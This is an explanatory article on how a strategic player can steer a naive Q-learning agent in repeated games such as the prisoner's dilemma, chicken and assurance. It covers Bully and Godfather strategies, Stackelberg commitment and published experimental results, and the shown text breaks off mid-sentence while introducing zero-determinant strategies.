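# Steering a Naive Q-Learner in a Repeated Game

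## The learner, the game and what it means to steer

Q-learning is a method for a computer program to learn by trial and error which of its actions bring the highest reward. The program keeps an estimate of each action's value and corrects it after every try. Christopher Watkins proposed the method in 1989 for a program that acts alone in a world with fixed rules. People also use it where the payoff depends on another player's choices, and economists study it as a model of competing pricing software. The other player may work out how the estimates change and choose its own moves accordingly. Steering means choosing moves in a repeated game for their effect on what a learning opponent will do later. The player that does this is the steering player, and the program that adapts is the learner.

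### The games

In a repeated game, the same two players play a single round, called the stage game, many times. In each round they choose their actions simultaneously, and a payoff table determines what each receives. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, studied stage games with two actions, "cooperate" and "defect". Three of their games appear below, with one column per game because both players face the same payoffs.

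| Player's move | Other's move | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff against a given behaviour of the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is always to defect, which yields 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if they defect. In chicken, the best response is the opposite of the other player's action, while in assurance it is the same action. If the other player in assurance cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 3p on average and defecting yields 1 + p, so cooperating is better when p exceeds one half.

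A Nash equilibrium is a pair of behaviours in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one, mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Chicken has two in which nobody randomises, and each player prefers the one where it defects and the other cooperates. Assurance also has two, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer the first. Littman and Stone also use the security level, the average payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. It is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and in assurance, and 1.5 in chicken.

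The prisoner's dilemma can arise in ordinary business. In Littman and Stone's example, two bidders meet every day at an auction of two items, each worth $4 to each bidder. Bids start at $1 and stop at $3. If each bidder bids on a different item, both pay $1 and gain $3. A bidder that bids on both items while its rival bids on only one gains $3.50, and the rival gains $0.50. If both bidders bid on both items, each gains only $1 on average.

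### The update

The simplest Q-learner is stateless: it has one action value per action and no memory of earlier rounds. After playing action b it makes the change

q(b) ← q(b) + α(payoff − q(b))

and leaves the values of all other actions as they were. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the newest payoff that the update closes.

Suppose a learner in the prisoner's dilemma has α = 0.2 and starting values of 2 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting. Suppose also, for now, that it always plays the higher-valued action, and that its partner defects twice and then cooperates.

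| Round | Learner | Partner | Learner's payoff | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 1 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | 1 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 2.20 | 1.96 |

In round 1 the value of defecting falls by 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. After round 2 it is just below the value of cooperating, which has not changed, so the learner switches to cooperating, even though defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. If the partner had defected again in round 3, the learner would have received 0, the value of cooperating would have fallen to 1.6, and the learner would have gone back to defecting. The partner would have received 5 in that round.

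Watkins's full method also covers worlds with several states, where an action can change the situation the program faces next. The learner then keeps a value for each pair of state s and action a, and updates it by

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α(payoff + γ · max q(s′, ·) − q(s, a)),

where s′ is the state that follows and max q(s′, ·) is the highest action value in it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future payoffs count. With γ = 0.9, an unending stream of payoffs of 1 is worth 10, so these values are on a larger scale than single payoffs.

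In a repeated game, the state is usually a record of the last round. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, give their learner four states, one for each combination of the two players' last moves. This memory-one learner has eight action values and, counting only its preferred action in each state, sixteen possible strategies. Littman and Stone's learner remembers only its own last action. Even this smaller memory lets a learner connect a partner's punishment with the move that provoked it, which a stateless learner cannot do.

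### Choosing an action

A learner that always took the best-looking action might never discover that another one is better, so Q-learners deliberately try other actions from time to time. Two rules are common:

- **ε-greedy:** with probability 1 − ε the learner plays the action with the highest value, and with probability ε it picks one at random from all its actions. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it plays the lower-valued action in 5% of rounds.
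- **Softmax**, also called Boltzmann exploration: the learner plays each action with a probability proportional to exp(q/τ), where τ is the temperature. A high temperature makes the choice nearly even and a low one makes it nearly certain.

Under ε-greedy, the learner's usual action depends only on the order of the values, so a tiny change can flip it. Softmax also takes into account the size of the gap between them. With the values at the end of the example, 2.20 and 1.96, a softmax learner cooperates in about 56% of rounds at τ = 1 and about 92% at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01 it would defect roughly once in 26 billion rounds. These settings strongly affect whether steering works.

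### A guarantee that needs a fixed partner

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the action values converge to the correct ones with probability 1. The proof requires that the average payoff and the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action. The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rate must shrink, though not so fast that learning stops early. (Formally, the rates used for each action add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.)

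A partner with fixed behaviour satisfies the first requirement, because the learner can treat it as part of the environment. If the partner in the assurance game cooperates at random in 70% of rounds, cooperating earns the learner 2.1 on average and defecting earns 1.7. The learner's value estimates settle at these averages, so it cooperates, which is its best response. The partner may also react to what the learner did, as long as the rule behind its reactions stays the same and the learner's states record whatever the rule depends on. A partner that copies the learner's previous move is therefore a fixed environment for a learner that remembers the last round, but not for a stateless one.

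The guarantee no longer holds when the partner's behaviour changes in ways that the states do not capture. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the best response to a partner that always plays rock, but only until that partner changes its policy. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) call programs that run Q-learning while ignoring the other players "independent learners", and note that their values may not converge when the others are also learning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) call Q-learning "misspecified" in a game because it records a value for each of its own actions, while the payoff also depends on the other player's action, which it does not observe.

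Designers know about this and use independent learners anyway. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the assumption of a stationary environment false but describes the approach as simple and scalable, with good results in some cooperative and competitive tasks. Many designers also hold the learning rate constant, which violates the third of Watkins and Dayan's requirements. They do this, Meylahn and Schäfer explain, because a constant rate keeps the learner responsive when conditions change. That responsiveness also gives a partner a way to influence the learner at any point in the game.

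### What a steering player can move

Steering works because of two facts. The first is that the learner's payoff depends on the other player's move. When the learner defects in the prisoner's dilemma, the other player's move determines whether the learner's value for defecting moves toward 5 or 1. When the learner cooperates, that move determines whether its value for cooperating moves toward 3 or 0.

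The second is that the learner's estimate of an action's value doesn't change until it plays that action again. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, describe this as critical to the structure of the algorithm. They show that earlier mathematical models, which in effect updated all the values at once, described a different learning process. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes a variant, synchronous Q-learning, that does update every value at once. It needs to know the payoff each unplayed action would have given. An ordinary Q-learner doesn't have this information, so it can update only the value of the action it played.

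Frozen values can mislead a learner even when nobody is steering. Banchio and Mantegazza analysed two ε-greedy learners in a prisoner's dilemma. While both cooperate, each learns from occasional experiments that defecting earns a high reward. Soon both defect, and the value of defecting falls. Because they now seldom try cooperating, its value stays close to what it was when both cooperated, so they return to it. The cycle repeats, and they cooperate most of the time. A steering player can cause the same sequence deliberately.

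The payoff table limits how much a partner can steer the learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, payoffs for cooperating run from 0 to 3 and payoffs for defecting from 1 to 5. The ranges overlap, so a partner can put a stateless learner's two values in either order. In Littman and Stone's fourth game, deadlock, cooperating yields 3 or 2 and defecting yields 0 or 1, so once the learner has tried both actions often enough, no sequence of moves by the partner can make defecting look better.

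### Steering is not tampering

In a related attack, reward poisoning, the attacker changes the payoff signal itself. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) places the attacker between the environment and a Q-learner. When the environment produces a payoff r, the learner receives r + δ, where the attacker chooses any δ up to some maximum size. The paper proves that the attack must fail if this maximum is small enough compared with the advantage of the best action over the others, and that above a higher threshold the attacker can impose the behaviour it wants in all but a finite number of rounds. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test, for a broad class of environments, of whether an attacker can succeed while the total size of its changes grows more slowly than the number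 of rounds.

A steering player cannot add a perturbation δ to the learner's reward. An attacker who wants to discourage a learner from defecting could make defection appear to pay −10, whereas a partner in the prisoner's dilemma can only lower that payoff to 1, and only by defecting itself. The partner also gives up some of its own payoff along the way. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, say the main difference between their work and reward poisoning is that the game constrains the players' influence on each other. Their strategic player still has as much information as the attacker of Zhang and colleagues, since it knows the learner's rule and observes every move, and can therefore compute the action values.

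Restricting the steering player to moves is realistic in many settings. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), a study of attacks on trained game-playing programs, gives the example of a trader who can affect the data a rival receives by sending orders to an exchange, but cannot alter that data directly. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) uses "steering" in a different sense, for a mediator outside the game who guides the players with information and payments, tools a steering player doesn't have.

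### Three aims

A steering player may want one of three things, and they differ in what they do to the learner.

The steering player may want to choose among several equilibria. Littman and Stone ran pairs of strategies for 30,000 rounds, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the payoffs of the last 5,000 rounds. In the assurance game, two stateless learners averaged 1.43 with a wide spread, because some pairs settled on mutual cooperation and others on mutual defection. A partner that cooperated in every round averaged 2.85 against the same learner, with almost no variation, and the learner gained as well. In chicken, the players' interests diverge, since the steering player will prefer the equilibrium that gives it 3.5 and the learner 1.5. In game theory, a Stackelberg leader is a player that commits to a strategy and lets the other adjust.

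Sustaining cooperation is a different task. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma stage game, so the steering player has to make defection unprofitable over time. In Littman and Stone's runs, two learners that remembered their own last action averaged 1.20 against each other, while a partner that copied the learner's last action earned 2.95 against such a learner.

The last aim is to hold the learner in an action that is bad for it, for example cooperating while the steering player defects. Littman and Stone doubted that any player could get an opponent to accept the payoff of 0 repeatedly. But they suggested that a partner who knew the update rule and its parameters in detail might teach a stateless learner to cooperate, exploit it for several rounds and then return to cooperating. Arslantas and colleagues later used that knowledge to compute a strategy. In their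 prisoner's dilemma, two Q-learners cooperated 95% of the time. When the strategic player replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60% because the strategic player defected in some of the rounds in which it had induced the learner to cooperate. Its payoff roughly doubled, from 0.10 to 0.21 on the scale of that experiment. It could hardly have defected in all of those rounds, because each defection lowers the value the learner assigns to cooperating, and only a round in which both players cooperate raises it again.

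## Choosing a target and committing to one action

The simplest way to steer a Q-learner is to play the same action in every round. The learner then faces a fixed environment, so it ends up playing its best response to that action. The steering player only has to decide which action to repeat.

Littman and Stone call this strategy Bully. The steering player needs to know both payoff tables, its own and the learner's. It goes through its own actions one at a time, looks up the learner's best response to each, and notes what it would earn itself if the learner played that response. It then repeats the action with the highest of these payoffs. If M₁(i, j) is the steering player's payoff and M₂(i, j) the learner's when they play actions i and j, Bully plays

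i* = the i that maximises M₁(i, j*(i)), where j*(i) = the j that maximises M₂(i, j).

If two responses to an action are equally good for the learner, Littman and Stone consider it safest to assume the learner will choose the one that gives the steering player the lower payoff.

| Game | Steering player always plays | Learner's best response | Steering player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect | 1.5 |
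| Chicken | **Defect** | Cooperate | 3.5 |
| Assurance | **Cooperate** | Cooperate | 3 |
| Assurance | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | **Defect** | Defect | 1 |

Bully therefore always defects in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, and always cooperates in assurance. Its choices are in bold.

In chicken, a learner facing constant defection receives 1 for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating. Littman and Stone's stateless learner also counts future payoffs, with a discount factor of 0.9. This adds 13.5 to both values, so they settle near 14.5 for defecting and 15 for cooperating. Once the value of defecting falls below the value of cooperating, the learner cooperates in every round in which it doesn't explore. How soon this happens depends on its settings, especially its starting values and exploration rate.

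### The Stackelberg value

Bully is a form of Stackelberg commitment, an idea from the economics of two-firm markets. A firm that fixes its output before its rival chooses may earn more than if both chose at once. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates this with a small game. In each cell below, the steering player's payoff comes first.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays right |
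|---|---|---|
| Steering player plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Steering player plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the steering player 1 more than down, whatever the learner does. If both players choose at once and reason correctly, the steering player plays up, the learner plays left, and each gets 1. If the steering player commits to down, the learner's best response is right and the steering player gets 2, even though down is never its own best response.

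In the standard model, the commitment must be absolute, and the other player must see it before choosing. Conitzer points out that announcing "down" would not be enough, because the steering player would still gain by switching to up, and the other player would expect that. A Q-learner responds to the payoffs it has received rather than predicting what the steering player will do, so a steering player that has played down for long enough needs no contract or announcement.

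The steering player can do better still by committing to a mixed action, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose it plays up with probability p. The learner's expected payoff is then p from left and 1 − p from right, so right is the better response when p is below one half. When the learner plays right, the steering player's expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. This is 2.49 at p = 0.49 and approaches 2.5 as p approaches one half.

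The Stackelberg value is the highest average payoff that a player can reach in this way, over all its pure and mixed actions, when the other player best responds. To compute it, the steering player takes each learner action j in turn and looks for the probabilities pᵢ that maximise its own payoff

Σ pᵢ M₁(i, j), subject to Σ pᵢ (M₂(i, j) − M₂(i, k)) ≥ 0 for every other learner action k.

The condition ensures that j is a best response. Each of these problems is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly even for large tables. The best solution among them gives the Stackelberg value. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) notes that many studies of play against learning opponents use this value as their benchmark.

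The Stackelberg value is at least as high as the player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the stage game, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey of the links between game theory and reinforcement learning. Conitzer explains that a player can always commit to its strategy from an equilibrium, and every action the other player uses in that equilibrium is then a best response. If the other player breaks ties in the committed player's favour, the committed player does at least as well as in the equilibrium. This argument does not cover commitment to a single action. A player that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose every round to an opponent that has learned to play paper, while a player that chooses each action with probability one third breaks even on average.

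In chicken, assurance and the prisoner's dilemma, mixing adds nothing. Let the steering player cooperate with probability p:

- In chicken the learner cooperates while p is below one half. The steering player then earns 3.5 − 0.5p, which is highest at p = 0.
- In assurance the learner cooperates while p is above one half. The steering player earns 2 + p, which is highest at p = 1.
- In the prisoner's dilemma the learner defects at every p. The steering player earns 1 − p, which is highest at p = 0.

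The Stackelberg values are therefore 3.5, 3 and 1, and Bully's single action reaches all three.

Where mixing does help, it is risky against a Q-learner. At p = 0.49 in Conitzer's game, the learner's actions, left and right, have average payoffs of 0.49 and 0.51, but each single payoff is 0 or 1. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the learner's estimate of an action's value has a standard deviation of about 0.11, several times the 0.02 gap between the averages. The learner will therefore often prefer left, and in those rounds the steering player averages 0.49 instead of 2.49. The steering player would do better with a wider gap. At p = 0.25, the learner's average payoffs are 0.25 and 0.75, and the steering player averages 2.25 when the learner plays right.

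This fragility is typical of mixed commitments. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved that in almost all games the best commitment is unique. It is either a single action to which the other player has only one best response, or a mixed action to which the other player has more than one, including one that gives the committed player a strictly lower payoff. They warn that a player who commits to something very close to such a mixed action can lose heavily if the other player makes small errors, as a Q-learner constantly does. A single repeated action gives the learner the same payoff every time it tries a given response, so varying payoffs don't add noise to its values.

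### Results against Q-learners

Littman and Stone's learners had a learning rate of 0.1, an exploration rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The table compares the average payoffs that Bully and a second stateless learner each earned against a stateless learner over the last 5,000 rounds. Standard deviations across the 100 matches are in brackets.

| Game | Bully | Second stateless learner |
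|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3.375 (0.007) | 2.452 (0.703) |
| Assurance | 2.850 (0.009) | 1.431 (0.760) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.202 (0.011) | 1.179 (0.115) |
| Deadlock | 2.950 (0.003) | 2.804 (0.008) |

Bully's payoffs fall short of the Stackelberg value in chicken and assurance because the learner keeps exploring. With two actions, it strays from its best response in a fraction ε/2 of rounds. The steering player's average is then

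(1 − ε/2) × target payoff + (ε/2) × payoff when the learner strays,

where the target payoff is what it earns when the learner best responds. With ε = 0.1 this gives:

- **Chicken:** 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375
- **Assurance:** 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.850
- **Prisoner's dilemma:** 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.200
- **Deadlock:** 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.950

All four values agree with the experiment to within 0.002. A learner with n actions chooses an action other than its greedy one in a fraction ε(n − 1)/n of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploration helps the steering player, who receives 5 each time the learner cooperates while exploring.

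If a learner strays at random in 5% of 5,000 rounds, chance alone gives Bully's average payoff a standard deviation across matches of about 0.008 in chicken and 0.009 in assurance. Littman and Stone measured 0.007 and 0.009, so in practically every match the learner must have settled on its best response before the last 5,000 rounds began. Giving the learner a memory of its own last action changed Bully's payoff by at most 0.004 in any of the games, as expected when the partner's behaviour never depends on the past.

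The results for two learners vary far more. In the assurance game, allowing for both players' exploration, a pair that settles on mutual cooperation should average about 2.8, and a pair that settles on mutual defection about 1.0. The mean of 1.431 and standard deviation of 0.760 are both consistent with roughly 24 of the 100 pairs reaching cooperation and the rest defection.

Bully earns more than a second learner partly because it doesn't explore, and so avoids the deliberate mistakes that exploration involves. Deadlock shows how much this can matter, because a learner there cooperates without being steered and Bully still earns 0.15 more than a second learner. The advantage is only 0.02 in the prisoner's dilemma, but it is 0.92 in chicken and 1.42 in assurance, far too large for the lack of exploration to explain.

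Larger tests had more mixed results. In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham ran a tournament over a wide range of games that included Bully and BullyMixed, a version that can commit to mixed actions. BullyMixed did well against the adaptive algorithms, including Q-learning, but the fixed strategies earned little against opponents that did not adapt.

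*Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2014) tested 11 algorithms against each other in 600 games, with 100,000 rounds per match. One of them, "determined", finds the stage game's Nash equilibria, picks the one with the highest payoff for itself and always plays its strategy from that equilibrium. Against a Q-learner, it was among the three best algorithms, but so was another Q-learner, with no statistically clear difference between them. Averaged over many kinds of game, then, committing to a fixed strategy was not clearly better than learning. The test may understate what Bully could achieve, since "determined" considers only equilibrium actions. In Conitzer's game, "determined" would play up and get 1, while Bully would play down and get 2. Zawadzki and colleagues mention the Stackelberg variant in a footnote but did not test it.

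### Who gains

Littman and Stone report only the payoff of the player facing the learner, but the same formula gives the learner's average. Against Bully, the learner earns about 2.95 in assurance, 1.48 in chicken and 0.95 in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with the 1.43, 2.45 and 1.18 it would have averaged against another stateless learner.

In the assurance game both players gain, but the learner ends up slightly ahead of the player steering it, because when it experiments with defection it still receives 2, while its partner's payoff falls by 3. Two learners' only difficulty is reaching mutual cooperation, which a partner that always cooperates removes. Littman and Stone note that two learners find cooperation harder to reach as the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 2 towards 3. Bully's choice stays the same throughout that range, because cooperating remains the learner's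 best response to a partner that always cooperates. Above 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

In chicken, the steering player gains at the learner's expense. When two learners play each other, they also tend to end up with one defecting and the other cooperating, but each has a chance of getting the better role. A steering player that commits to defecting removes that chance and pushes the learner into the equilibrium where its payoff is lower. That payoff is 1.5, exactly the learner's security level, so the steering player cannot push it much lower. The learner's average falls to 1.48 only because of its own exploration.

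Committing to one action gains the steering player almost nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because the learner does best by defecting whatever fixed probability of cooperating the steering player chooses. The Stackelberg value of the stage game is therefore no higher than the payoff from mutual defection. To get more, the steering player has to make its behaviour depend on what the learner does. In *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024) let the leader commit to a plan for the whole repeated game, including threats, and show that in the prisoner's dilemma this gives the leader a strictly higher payoff than repeating the best one-round commitment. Littman and Stone's Godfather strategy, which rewards and punishes, is such a plan.

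The Stackelberg value is a limit only while the learner best responds to fixed behaviour. A partner that keeps changing its play can exploit the time the learner takes to adjust before it best responds again. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) note in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, against some widely used learning rules, such play can beat the one-round Stackelberg value by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the game.

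### When both players commit

Bully works because the other player adapts. If both players in chicken use it, both defect in every round and receive 1, the lowest payoff in the table. Two learners would eventually leave mutual defection, since each would find that cooperating yields 1.5, but two Bullies never do because neither responds to its payoffs. The slides for Stone and Littman's *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games* summarize this as "Bully overpowers others, but loses to self". They clash in chicken because each player wants a different equilibrium. In assurance, two Bullies would both cooperate and receive 3 each.

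The choice between learning and committing therefore becomes a game of its own. For chicken, one's average payoffs are:

| | Partner learns | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | 2.45 | 1.48 |
| Always defect | 3.38 | 1.00 |

A player does better to commit if its opponent is learning, and to learn if its opponent has committed. This is chicken again, with learning in place of cooperating. Littman and Stone describe a "meta-game" in which two smart opponents each put off learning until the last possible moment, and they observe that chicken rewards a player for seeming too stupid to change its mind.

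More sophisticated agents can fall into the same trap. Opponent shaping means training an agent to account for how its play changes another agent's learning. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) applied two opponent-shaping methods to a version of chicken in which defecting against a cooperator earns 40, cooperating against a defector earns 0 and mutual defection gives each agent −30. The agents could predict each other's choices, so the setting differs from ordinary repeated play. When one agent looked further ahead in its opponent's learning than the other did, it could earn close to 40, in one example by switching to unconditional defection. When both looked far ahead using a simplified calculation, they could end in mutual defection, each expecting its own defection to make the other give way.

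*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) traces such "arrogant" behaviour to a false assumption in LOLA, an early opponent-shaping method. A LOLA agent treats its opponent as a naive learner, even when the opponent is another LOLA agent. The paper's method trains two agents to have correct expectations of each other's learning. It converged over a wider range of settings, but the paper also proves that correct expectations alone do not make agents keep to outcomes that are stable under ordinary learning.

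A player can avoid the clash by checking whether its opponent is yielding. Powers and Shoham built an algorithm that starts with BullyMixed and tracks its recent average payoff. If that average stays below what the commitment should earn, the algorithm can switch to best responding. When each algorithm in the tournament played a copy of itself, theirs had the second-best results, while Bully and BullyMixed finished near the bottom. But Powers and Shoham's algorithm always gives way to an opponent that never checks, and in their version of chicken it then gets 1 per round while the opponent gets 4.

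## Rewarding and punishing a learner that remembers

In the prisoner's dilemma, a steering player can earn far more from a conditional strategy than from repeating one action. If the steering player defects whenever the learner defected in the previous round, the learner gains in the round when it defects and loses in the next. To learn from this, the learner has to remember its last move.

### Godfather

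Littman and Stone named their conditional strategy Godfather, after the offer that nobody can refuse. Before the game, the steering player picks a pair of actions, one for each player, that gives both of them more than their security levels. It then follows three rules:

1. In the first round, play its own half of the pair.
2. If the learner has just played its half, play its own half again.
3. If the learner has just done anything else, play whatever holds the learner to its security level in the next round.

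In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has a security level of 1, and only mutual cooperation gives both players more. If Godfather defects, the learner can get at most 1. Godfather therefore cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. This is tit-for-tat, the strategy that won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments.

Godfather also copies the learner's last move in assurance and chicken. In chicken, an outcome where only one player defects gives the other exactly its security level of 1.5, so mutual cooperation is again the only pair of moves that gives both players more than their security levels. But if the learner keeps defecting, Godfather gets only 1 per round by defecting to punish it, when it could get 1.5 by cooperating.

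For a threat to work, the learner must also prefer some outcomes to others. Knobbout and Vreeswijk (2011), in *Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following*, describe a game in which the learner receives 0 whatever either player does, so neither Godfather nor Bully can influence that learner.

### How the threat enters the value table

Littman and Stone's second learner has two states, "I cooperated last round" and "I defected last round". The state determines what Godfather will do next, so the learner faces a fixed environment. With a discount factor of 0.9, its action values in the prisoner's dilemma settle as follows.

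| Learner's last action | Godfather's move now | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 + 0.9 × 30 = **30** | 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 + 0.9 × 30 = **27** | 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3 |

The first number in each sum is the immediate payoff. The second is the discounted value of the state the action leads to. Before discounting, that state is worth 30 after cooperating and 27 after defecting. A learner that has just cooperated can gain 2 by defecting, but it then starts the next round in a state worth 3 less, or 2.7 less after discounting, so cooperating is better. Cooperating is also better after a defection, even though its immediate payoff is 0, because it ends the punishment.

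The threat works only if the learner gives enough weight to future rewards. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation yields 5 and then 0 over two rounds, while cooperating throughout yields 3 in each. Cooperation is the best response only if 3 + 3γ exceeds 5, which requires a discount factor γ above two thirds. Between one quarter and two thirds, the learner does best by alternating between defection and cooperation, and below one quarter by always defecting.

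A stateless learner links Godfather's punishment to the wrong action. If it cooperates, defects once and then cooperates twice more, its payoffs are 3, 5, 0 and 3. It attributes the 5 to defecting and the 0, which is the punishment for defecting, to cooperating. Adding a discount factor doesn't help, because the learner has only one state, so its estimate of future payoffs is the same after either action.

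What a stateless learner does instead depends on how a single change of action pays, compared with continuing as before.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner has been cooperating: cooperate again | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Learner has been cooperating: defect once | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Learner has been defecting: defect again | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learner has been defecting: cooperate once | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

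In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting looks better to the learner in both situations. In assurance, its current habit looks better, whichever action that is. In chicken, the action that isn't its current habit always looks better, so the learner can't settle on either.

### Results with and without memory

The table gives Godfather's average payoffs in Littman and Stone's experiments, with standard deviations across the 100 matches in brackets.

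| Game | Against the stateless learner | Against the learner that remembers its last action |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.383 (0.324) | 2.947 (0.004) |
| Assurance | 1.387 (0.683) | 2.805 (0.010) |
| Chicken | 2.849 (0.010) | 2.948 (0.004) |

The results with memory are what the value table predicts. The learner prefers cooperating in both states, so it cooperates in 95% of rounds and defects in the other 5% only because it explores. Godfather repeats each of these moves one round later. Both players therefore cooperate in 0.95² = 90.25% of rounds and both defect in 0.25%. In 4.75% of rounds only the learner defects, and in another 4.75% only Godfather does. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather should average

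0.9025 × 3 + 0.0475 × 0 + 0.0475 × 5 + 0.0025 × 1 = 2.9475.

The same calculation gives 2.805 in assurance and 2.9475 in chicken. The measured averages are within 0.001 of all three calculated values, and their tiny standard deviations imply that the learner learned to cooperate in nearly every match.

Godfather's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is less than half as high when the learner has no memory. Its measured average of 1.383 is somewhat above the 1.15 it would get if the learner always preferred to defect, and results vary widely between matches. Littman and Stone take this as a sign that Godfather sometimes lures the stateless learner into cooperating. In assurance, Godfather does no better than a second stateless learner, which averaged 1.431. When the learner starts defecting, Godfather punishes it by defecting too, which makes defection the learner's best response. Bully avoids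 this problem by always cooperating.

Memory makes a learner easier to threaten. Littman and Stone point out that an agent might benefit from convincing a steering player that it is too limited to be worth threatening.

### Cycles of forgetting in chicken

Godfather averaged 2.849 against the stateless learner in chicken, which surprised Littman and Stone. The high average and low variation suggested steady mutual cooperation, but this learner cannot respond to a threat. They found that the learner cooperated for a while, tried defecting, and then returned to cooperating, repeating this cycle every few dozen rounds.

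The cycle results from the payoffs in chicken. While the learner is cooperating, it occasionally tries defecting, which yields 3.5 and raises the value of defecting until it exceeds the value of cooperating. The learner then switches to defecting. The first defection yields 3.5, but the next ones yield only 1, so the value of defecting falls again. When the learner returns to cooperating, it receives 1.5 in the first round and 3 after that. Its table doesn't record that only the first defection yields a high payoff, so the cycle repeats.

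In the prisoner's dilemma, returning to cooperation is harder because the learner gets 0 for its first cooperative move, less than the 1 it would get by continuing to defect. Godfather cooperates in the next round, and if the learner has already gone back to defecting, it receives 5, which makes the return harder still.

Two learners that remembered only their own last actions showed a similar pattern in chicken, averaging 2.868. Neither could carry out a threat, because neither remembered what the other had done. But each adapted to the other's defections, and this adaptation had much the same effect as a punishment.

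### When a threat is worth using

Godfather improves on Bully most in the prisoner's dilemma, where it earns 2.947 against the learner with memory and Bully earns 1.198. In assurance, Godfather earns slightly less than Bully because it punishes even the learner's accidental defections. In chicken, Bully earns 3.374 against the same learner, but Littman and Stone suggest that Godfather may be safer there because two Godfathers would cooperate with each other.

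This cooperation can break down if either player makes a mistake. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, show that if one tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and the other by defecting, they swap moves every round forever. They used Q-learning to find a strategy with a two-round memory that avoids this cycle. It mostly copies the opponent's last move, but cooperates after two rounds of mutual defection.

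Later work supports the basic result in other settings. *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024) placed Q-learners among neighbours, some of whom played tit-for-tat. Learners with no tit-for-tat neighbours preferred defection in every state. Those with one began to cooperate, and those with two or more preferred cooperation in every state.

*Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) compares how fixed strategies perform against a learner that gradually changes its strategy to raise its own payoff. This learner isn't a Q-learner. Against tit-for-tat, it quickly learned to cooperate, and both players' payoffs rose throughout. It also learned to cooperate against "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that keeps an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one, but learning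 could take longer and the steering player's payoff could fall along the way.

### Demanding a larger share

Tit-for-tat gives both players the same long-run average, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can enforce unequal payoffs too. They call their strategies zero-determinant strategies, after a matrix determinant that equals zero in their proof. Each one forces a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. The extortionate ones force

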